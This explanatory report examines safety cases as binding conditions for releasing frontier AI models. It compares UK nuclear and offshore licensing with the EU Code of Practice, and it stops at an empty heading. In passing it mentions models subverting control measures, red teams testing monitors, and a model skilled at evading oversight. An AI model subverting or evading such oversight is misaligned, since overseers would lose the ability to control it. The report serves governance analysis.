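# Safety cases as binding conditions for releasing frontier AI models

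## What is a safety case, and what would make it a binding condition for release?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and aviation have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, AI companies and government bodies have proposed writing them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chat assistants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

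*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to assure safety by following specific rules about how to build the product. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies no reason to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the company chooses its own methods and has to explain why they are enough. That suits frontier AI fairly well, because nobody can yet specify a set of precautions that would reliably keep such a model safe.

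A safety case becomes a deployment gate, a condition that a model must meet before its developer may release it, only when some rule ties the release to the case. Without such a rule, a company can write a safety case for its board and release the model anyway.

### The four components

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A threshold like this is an acceptance criterion, the stated test for whether a risk is acceptable. Criteria can also be comparative (a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a human driver) or use a proxy, such as a capability that the model must not have. In every case, the objective must concern an outcome. "We ran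 the best available tests" is not a sufficient objective, because a developer could run them all on a dangerous model.

The arguments in a safety case break its objective into smaller claims that together imply it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses two methods to build a case about cyberattacks. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, such as one claim for each way an attacker might use the model, and depends on a further claim that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly ("the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities") with a testable one ("the model fails this set of vulnerability tests"), and depends on a further claim that the tests resemble the real activity. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

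Evidence can be test results, expert judgement, a mathematical proof or a record of how the company works, but a safety case still needs an argument for why the evidence supports its claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), assurance researchers at the University of York, point out in their critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the cyber template gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, but no reasoning that connects the two.

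A safety case's scope sets the conditions under which its argument holds: which version of the model, who can use it, with which safeguards, and for how long. Buhl and colleagues imagine a case that lapses once better prompting and tooling have used up a one-year allowance for improvement, or once the developer has added further training that uses more than 10% of the original computation. Goemans and colleagues think the case for an open release may need more foresight, because a developer can withdraw a model that it serves through its own website but cannot recall one whose weights (the trained parameters) it has let the public copy.

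Most safety cases written for frontier AI so far are sketches, which outline the claims and the evidence needed while some of that evidence is still missing. AISI started with sketches because it judged full cases impossible for models much more advanced than those available at the time. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues distinguish a sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument that a developer can fill in (*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*). By June 2025, the list on AISI's *Safety Cases* page included a cyber template and sketches or examples on controlling a misbehaving model, alignment through debate, and safeguards against misuse.

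### A sketch about biological weapons

Suppose a developer must argue, before releasing a model, that the model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. This is an inability argument, a claim that the model could not do the harmful thing even with its safeguards off. Both the sketch below and its twofold limit are invented.

| Part | What the developer writes | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
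| Scope | Public access through a website; the developer keeps the weights; valid for one year | Release plan |
| Top claim | The model does not give a novice meaningful help. Help is meaningful if novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as novices with only the internet | The three sub-claims below |
| Coverage | The scenarios tested include the easiest routes by which the model could help | Review by outside biosecurity specialists |
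| Performance | On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with the model stay under the twofold limit | Controlled study with safeguards off |
| Elicitation | The study drew out everything the model can do | Comparison with expert users and with the model working alone |
| Missing premise | Results at a computer predict what the same person could do in a laboratory | None yet |

The twofold limit exists because "meaningful" cannot be tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks largely agree on what to look for in a study of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model. The model must help non-experts reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and the uplift must be "material", meaning statistically significant and of meaningful size.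 How large that is remains open. Other frameworks are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether its method of risk modelling was precisely defined.

The sketch fails when filled in with published figures for the models of mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The performance claim therefore fails, and the elicitation claim looks weak as well, because the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The study was small (57 people) and could not blind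 its participants, but even at the lower end of the interval, LLMs more than doubled novices' accuracy.

The obvious reply for a developer in that position is that answers on a screen do not make a weapon. That reply is available because the argument has no premise linking test answers to real-world uplift, and real risk assessments lack one too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) openly relies on benchmark scores as a proxy for real-world uplift, while *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, calls a novice's practical ability at the bench the "missing link".

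In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the novices had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the laboratory steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). However, the LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, though few differences were statistically significant. Pooling the data afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the LLMs may have given no help or may have more than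 doubled success.

They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants did not have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one project, and both the models and users' skill with them were likely to improve. AISI adds that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation, such as that the relevant staff have the right training.

### When does the argument bind?

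Five questions decide whether a text like this one controls a release.

1. Must the developer make the argument?
2. Who sets the acceptance criterion?
3. Who judges whether the case meets it?
4. Does that judgement come before release?
5. Is release unlawful without acceptance?

Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already set the criterion for acceptable risk after weighing the model's benefits, which they call a normative exercise. Buhl and colleagues note that where a regulator is involved, it typically sets the objectives, but that developers sometimes choose them, in which case reviewers should assess the choice. In safety-critical engineering, according to Feakins and colleagues, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In a company's own process, the company is the risk owner. Buhl and colleagues also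 describe industries, including nuclear power, in which a regulator must approve the case before it grants a licence to build or operate.

Three simple regimes give different answers.

| | Publish | File | Have it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer make the argument? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sets the criterion? | The developer | Usually the developer | The authority, or the developer with its approval |
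| Who judges? | Any reader, without legal effect | Officials may read and comment | The authority |
| Judgement before release? | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Release unlawful without acceptance? | No | No | Yes |

If the law only requires publication, the biological sketch serves as a disclosure. The developer posts it with its missing premise and releases the model. Biologists may write that a study done at a computer cannot support a claim about laboratories, and journalists may report the criticism, but the model stays available unless the developer changes its mind.

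Under a filing rule, the developer sends the same text to an agency. An official may spot the gap and write back, but has no power to delay the release. Buhl and colleagues still see some value in this, because regulators learn how developers reason and can gain experience reviewing cases before they are given any stronger powers. If someone is later harmed, a court deciding whether the developer was negligent could also use the text as a record that the developer released the model knowing it had no evidence for the laboratory premise.

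Only the last regime makes acceptance of the sketch a binding condition for release. The authority returns the sketch, perhaps asking for a bench trial, and releasing the model in the meantime would be illegal. Lawyers call this a permissioning regime, in which an activity may not start until an authority has accepted the operator's case.

Mixed arrangements are possible, and a "yes" to the last question means less if the developer controls the criterion. Suppose a developer changes its claim from one about computer-based tasks to one about laboratory work, and offers a trial with the same results as Hong and colleagues'. The case would fail against a twofold limit, because the interval reaches 2.62, but it would pass against a threefold limit. If the developer had chosen the threefold limit, a regulator who could only check whether the developer met its own limit would have to accept the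 case.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

Buhl and colleagues base the safety case method on the assumption that a system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. The developer therefore has the burden of proving that the system is safe. In regulation, this principle is called affirmative safety.

With the same twofold limit, the bench trial data lead to opposite decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show safety, it has to show that the true effect is below two. The interval runs up to 2.62, so the developer has not shown this and must hold the model back. If the government must show danger, it has to show that the effect is two or more. The central estimate is 1.42 and the interval goes down to 0.74, so the government has not shown this either and the model can be released.

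The burden of proof also affects the incentive to produce good evidence. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. If the government bears the burden, failing to detect a real effect favours release, so a developer gains little by paying for a larger trial. If the developer bears it, an inconclusive result delays release. Some harmless models will then have to wait, possibly for a long time if nobody can produce the missing evidence.

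The wording of a criterion can determine who bears the burden of proof. Because "material" uplift has to be statistically significant, a model crosses that line only if a study detects an effect. An undersized study can miss a real effect and leave the model on the safe side, so the burden falls on whoever suspects danger, even if the developer wrote the whole safety case. The standard of proof also matters. Hong and colleagues put the probability that LLMs help at all on a typical task at 85.5%. With that trial as evidence, a government would succeed if it had to show only that some help was more likely than not, but it would fail under the twofold limit.

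Developers have sometimes accepted the burden of showing that a model is safe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects companies' own assessments of their models. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had crossed CB-1, one of its chemical and biological thresholds, so it treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. For another 2025 model, ruling out the further threshold, CB-2, was "less clear", but the model's status stayed at CB-1. The two results may well have differed in strength, but the company itself decided when doubt counted against release.

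### Why a stated pass condition helps alignment

In many disputes in alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, neither side has said what would change its mind. AISI lists some of these disputes, such as whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them, and treats the breadth of disagreement as a reason to write safety case sketches now. If a developer commits to a condition, for example that a capable and well-motivated red team (people hired to break the safety measures) must fail to get a model past its monitors, critics can challenge the condition, the red team or the result. Goemans and colleagues expect explicit reasoning to expose such disagreements, and it probably does so even when the safety case is bad.

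Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on frontier AI uses safety cases to justify a finished model at the point of deployment, whereas engineers in other industries start the case at design and maintain it until they retire the system. A case written late can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method depends on arguments fitted to a particular system. An acceptance criterion can stay fixed while the argument for meeting it changes, but a developer that knows the criterion in advance can choose the tests most likely to satisfy it.

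## How do nuclear power, offshore oil and other industries enforce safety cases?

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and its offshore oil industry followed in the early 1990s. In both industries, an operator that starts up without the regulator's permission breaks the law. The nuclear regulator grants a licence early and then controls the project stage by stage, while the offshore regulator accepts or rejects one main document before an installation starts work.

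### Licensing a nuclear site

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 bars anyone from operating a reactor without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants licences through its Chief Nuclear Inspector. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes the ONR's discretion as broad.

ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists what a company has to submit when applying for a licence. The company describes the plant, explains why the site is suitable, and sets out its plans for emergencies, radioactive waste and decommissioning. It proves that it controls the land, which for a power reactor can mean a lease of several hundred years. It also submits a safety case, in as much detail as that stage allows. Much of the rest concerns the company itself, which needs enough staff who understand the design and can check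 contractors' work. ONR may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company follows its procedures as if it already held the licence and inspectors check whether the procedures work.

Inspectors then assess the argument. ONR's guide for them, *Safety cases*, calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, a company might claim that the fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults, and support this with calculations, experiments or operating records. Inspectors should not insist on any particular notation, but they should look for an honest account of where the case is optimistic, uncertain or weak. The company should disclose any use of artificial intelligence in writing the case. ONR also lists signs of a bad case, such as a description that does not match the plant as built, or a justification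 "bolted on" after the company had made its decisions.

If the inspectors find shortfalls, ONR tells the company what they are and gives it a chance to fix them. If the company doesn't fix them, the Chief Nuclear Inspector refuses the licence in writing, with reasons. The company has no statutory right of appeal. It can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, ask a court whether the decision was lawful, or apply again with a better dossier.

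A company that has the licence still needs ONR's permission to build and run the reactor. ONR must be satisfied with the safety case before it grants a licence, according to ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, but the case may still be at an early stage, and the company does not yet need the report that justifies construction. ONR therefore sets hold points, stages that the company may not pass without permission. These typically include pouring the first concrete for safety-significant buildings, bringing nuclear fuel onto the site, and starting the first chain reaction. The company submits a further safety case for each one, and ONR typically advises it to allow three months for a decision.

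Some hold points have more legal force than others. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) distinguishes primary powers from derived powers. Primary powers come from the 36 standard conditions attached to every licence, and defying one is an offence. Derived powers are those the operator gives ONR in its own internal procedures. They have no statutory basis, but if an operator ignores a decision made under them, ONR can consider using a primary power. Much of ONR's routine control therefore depends on procedures that the operator wrote.

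The operator has to keep the case current after start-up. It needs a process for justifying modifications, and ONR can require the operator to get its consent before making one. ONR also expects the operator to review the whole case at least every ten years. If the operator cannot justify running the plant until the next review, it needs an adequate case for the meantime and a plan for a safe shutdown.

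### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a gas leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. In 1990, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to submit safety cases and moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992.

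Under the current version, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE and the Secretary of State jointly act as the "competent authority" for oil and gas. The operator of a new production platform first sends the authority a notification of its design, early enough to take account of any comments. The operator also has an independent verifier examine and test the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, and must record any reservations the verifier expresses.

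The safety case must show three main things: that the company's management system is adequate to keep it within the law, that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has assessed the risks and chosen suitable measures to control them. What the operator wants to do determines how long the authority has to read the case and what happens if it has not replied by then. The authority can agree to shorter notice.

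| What the company wants to do | What it sends | Normal notice | If the authority has not replied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start up a new production platform | A safety case | Six months | The platform may not operate |
| Move a mobile drilling rig into place to operate in British waters | A safety case | Three months | The rig may not move there |
| Make a material change to an accepted case | A marked-up version of the case | Three months | The change has no effect |
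| Dismantle a fixed platform | A marked-up version of the case | Three months | Dismantling may not start |
| Drill a new well | A notification | 21 days | Drilling may start |

The last row is a weaker control because drilling can go ahead unless the authority objects to the notification. If an official is too overworked to respond, the company can drill, whereas in the other rows it would have to wait.

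Acceptance lifts the ban on operating the platform and binds the operator to follow the safety procedures described in its case. The Regulations do not define acceptance as a finding that the platform is safe. An operator prosecuted for departing from the procedures can defend itself by proving, for example, that following them would have been against the interests of safety and that it had no time to revise the case. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. Responsibility stays with the operator after acceptance. If one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk, stopping the activity if necessary, and tell the authority within 24 hours.

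If the authority finds the case unconvincing, it can ask for more information or changes. If it notifies the operator that the proposed measures are not enough to meet the law, the operator may not start, or must stop. The authority can also direct the operator to revise an accepted case within a set period of at least 28 days. If it rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the platform must shut down until the authority lifts the suspension.

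### As low as reasonably practicable

Neither regime requires operators to meet a numerical standard, apart from some fixed limits such as those on radiation exposure. The main acceptance criterion comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR treats this as the same duty as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

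The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

When the figures are available, an operator can put this as a formula. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁ for T years, that the accident would kill N people, and that V is the value placed on preventing one death. The operator may leave the precaution out only if

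C > g × V × N × T × (p₀ − p₁)

where g is how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be before it counts as grossly disproportionate.

In an invented example, a better gas detection system costs £3 million and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 25 years it would prevent 0.45 deaths on average. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £0.9 million, so the cost is about 3.3 times the benefit. An operator that set g at two would leave the system out, while an inspector who set it at ten would expect it to be installed. If the explosion were ten times less likely both with and without the system, the cost would be about 33 times the benefit, and few inspectors would insist on it. Parliament has not fixed g, so an operator and a regulator who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the system is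 required.

This test lets a regulator judge an argument without prescribing how to make it. The inspector can ask what else the operator could have done and why it did not. Where the industry has an established good practice, the operator has to match its results or explain why it fell short. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer accused of breaching the duty has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

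A weakness of ALARP is that its result depends on when it is applied. Moving a wall costs far more after the concrete has set than at the design stage, so an operator that builds first could argue that a safer layout is no longer reasonably practicable. ONR calls these "reverse" risk arguments and gives them as one reason for putting hold points on construction, when the site may not yet contain anything radioactive.

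American nuclear regulation relies more on numbers. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, cites the requirement that damage to a reactor's core be expected less than once in 10,000 years. With a numerical limit, the operator knows in advance what it has to show, although the estimated frequency is only as good as the reactor model used to calculate it. The limit also gives an operator that already meets it no reason to reduce the risk further, whereas ALARP requires any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

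### Regimes with a weaker gate, or an unfinished one

On land, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) cover sites such as refineries and chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Operators of the sites with the largest amounts must send a safety report to the authority, which examines it and tells the operator its conclusions. The operator of a new site must wait for those conclusions but does not need the authority to accept the report or grant a licence. The authority must prohibit operation if it finds the safety measures seriously deficient.

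COMAH thus gives the authority a strong power but puts the burden of proof on it. If a report on an existing chemical plant leaves inspectors unsure whether a storage tank could rupture, the plant keeps running while they ask questions. They can close it based on the report only once they have found a serious deficiency. Offshore, the same doubt about a new platform would be enough to withhold acceptance.

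Automated vehicles are a closer comparison for AI because the regulator has to judge how software behaves on roads that nobody can fully specify in advance. In 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended that companies applying for authorisation submit a safety case. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then allowed the Secretary of State to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and to suspend or withdraw that authorisation later. Under the Act, the government sets the safety criterion through a statement of safety principles, which is meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

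In June 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full scheme was not yet in force in late 2026, so its design can be studied, but there is no record of how officials treat a weak safety case under it.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The accident record can't show whether safety cases prevent offshore disasters. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters were rare before the regulations too. British waters had produced gas for about 21 years when Piper Alpha burned. If a disaster of that size happened at random once every 21 years on average, the chance of going 38 years without one would still be about one in six (e^(−38/21) ≈ 0.16). The 21-year rate is also close to a guess, because it is estimated from a single disaster.

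Smaller accidents would provide more data, but HSE only began its national record of offshore oil and gas leaks in 1992, after Cullen recommended one, so it has no comparable figures from before safety cases. The regulations also came with a new regulator, and further rules on management and on fires and explosions followed in 1995, so even a clear fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone. Feakins and colleagues note that the argument for using safety cases in AI relies on their success in other industries, and the evidence for that success is too weak to support the argument.

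The evidence on how safety cases fail is better. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review that reported in 2009. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed the fire on fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

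The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the danger. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to passages of the review reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise.

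ONR reproduces the Nimrod review's list of general failings for its inspectors. The Nimrod had a safety case, so an inspector who checked only that one existed would have found no problem. But staff who operated the aircraft at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original safety case existed, and the full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The review also criticised safety cases that give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors who check the process and ignore the substance.

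Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes as succinct, home-grown and light on documents. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected that idea but accepted most of his others. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) counted 80 of his 84 recommendations as accepted, including an independent Military Airworthiness Authority. Previously, the ministry had flown the aircraft and paid for its safety case without having to satisfy an independent authority.

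Safety cases can become paper exercises even under an independent regulator. In 2025 the UK government asked a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the operator's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". A company that needs a signature before it can start has a reason to write for the person who signs. This is a reason for inspectors to check the plant as well as the document, but probably not a reason to remove the signature, since the Nimrod safety case became a paper exercise without one.

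### Why operators take a refusal seriously

A regulator that cannot afford specialists has to accept many of the operator's claims unchecked. ONR recovers the cost of its licensing work from the applicant and, by agreement, the cost of advice before the application. The applicant cannot choose a more lenient regulator. But the two sides may talk for years before a decision, and ONR warns its inspectors that too much early contact can affect their independence and lead a company to assume that ONR has accepted a draft. Inspectors who take an early copy of a safety case should give no feedback on it until the company has approved it internally and submitted it formally.

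Operators also know the criterion before they pay for a design, although its application remains open to argument. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) relayed complaints that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encourage risk aversion and add cost and delay. Its final report recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers accepted the recommendations and aim to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*), but the Dalton Nuclear Institute's *A radical reset* found little detail on how the government would carry them out. If ministers set the standard, ONR will still decide whether a particular case meets it, but with less freedom over how strict to be.

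Money and a clear standard matter more because the operator cannot start while the regulator is still reviewing the safety case, so every unanswered question delays it. Once a platform is producing oil, however, the regulator has to explain why it believes a suspension is necessary, and stopping work means lost production and idle crews. Refusing a new platform at the design stage is cheaper for everyone, which is one reason operators submit their designs before they write the safety case.

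## What does the EU Code of Practice require before a model is released?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm specific to those models' high-impact capabilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission released the Code's three chapters on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The rules on release are in the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

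Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it covers.

A company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under Measure 1.2, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation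 of large populations or important decision-makers.

### How a signatory decides which risks are acceptable

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk. Under Measure 4.1, the acceptance criteria for each risk must include measurable systemic risk tiers. The signatory defines these tiers by model capability and can add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the Code's list of four, the signatory can use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

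A model that reaches a tier can still be released if the signatory's safeguards make the risk acceptable. The unreached tier is probably meant to make companies plan ahead, because Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the safeguards each tier would need and to estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. If a new model passes the top tier, the company must add a higher one and explain the change in a changelog, but it doesn't need outside approval.

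The signatory must also justify why using its tiers ensures that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. This requirement is demanding, but the estimate behind it can be loose, because Measure 3.4 allows a signatory to express the probability and severity of harm with a single word such as "moderate". The Code also gives no method for combining risks. A model that falls just short of the top tier for both cyberattacks and loss of control could be more dangerous than either result suggests, because it would be good at both breaking into computers and evading oversight.

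Finally, the signatory must apply a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can already do, and that people get around the safeguards. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

A larger margin puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. When the margin is large, a result anywhere near the tier counts as reaching it, so the developer has to produce better evidence or add safeguards. An inconclusive test would still count in favour of release if the margin were very small.

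### When a release has to wait

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall a model it has already released.

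Unlike the requirements in nuclear power and offshore oil, this one applies to a company's own use of a model as well as to its release. It is also weaker, because the company that wants to release the model decides whether it has met the requirement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, does not have to accept that decision before the release. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision, and a signatory can answer that it does not.

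The drafters deliberately made outside input into these decisions optional. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains each change, and it describes this one as a clarification that such input was not required. Companies only had to disclose whether they used any.

### What the signatory has to write

Before release, the signatory writes a Model Report, which justifies to the AI Office why this particular model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires three things in it:

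- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any part that outside evaluators played

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to report its test results and how it obtained them. The signatory also compares the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full capability, and describes the safeguards' limitations. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that readers can judge the results for themselves. Under Measure 7.4, it attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

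The Model Report and the Framework together contain much of what a safety case contains, although the term "safety case" does not appear in the chapter.

| Part of a safety case | Nearest requirement in the chapter | What the requirement leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Risk tiers and other acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | How much harm is too much |
| Argument | Detailed justification (Measure 7.2) | How to break the main claim into smaller ones and connect each to evidence |
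| Evidence | Test results, samples and outside reports (Measures 7.3 and 7.4) | Which tests to use |
| Scope | Model versions and expected uses (Measure 7.1), conditions under which the justification fails (Measure 7.2) | An expiry date, although the report needs regular updates |

The first row describes the most serious gap. A tier describes what a model can do, not an outcome, so the signatory still has to argue that a model below the tier is unlikely to cause serious harm. The biological sketch lacked a similar premise. Appendix 3.1 addresses part of the problem by requiring tests with external validity, meaning that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. But the glossary suggests that a company can show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, which is easier than removing those differences.

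Measure 7.6 tells a signatory when to reopen its justification. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument. For example:

- one of the conditions it listed in advance comes true
- the model becomes more capable through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people start using the model in materially different ways
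- the model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- researchers develop much better tests, or find that the old ones were misleading

If the signatory itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. In the other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", during which the model can stay on the market unless the signatory decides the risk is no longer acceptable. Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies for the exemption described below. British nuclear and offshore operators review their whole safety cases far less often, but oil platforms change much more slowly than AI models.

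### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the signatory and have expertise in the risk concerned. The signatory must give them enough access, computing power and time. Appendix 3.4 treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. The signatory should also give them access, as appropriate, to any version of the model with few or no safeguards.

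A signatory can go ahead without a qualified evaluator in two cases. The first is when it can't find one despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is a "similarly safe or safer model".

To use this exemption, the company compares its new model with a safe reference model. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The company can disregard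 minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

A reference model must usually have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model that was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter can qualify without either if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models, but for a competitor's model the company would need all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

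If a model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still write a Model Report that explains why the model meets the conditions.

The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. The exemption for older models also matters less over time, because it only helps with new models that are no more capable than those of mid-2025. A chain of comparisons is more worrying, because Appendix 2 is unclear about whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, and each of five successive models scores 2% higher than the last, the fifth will score about 10% higher than the model the evaluators tested (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). The company is supposed to include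 a safety margin wide enough to prevent this, but it again chooses the margin itself.

### A worked example

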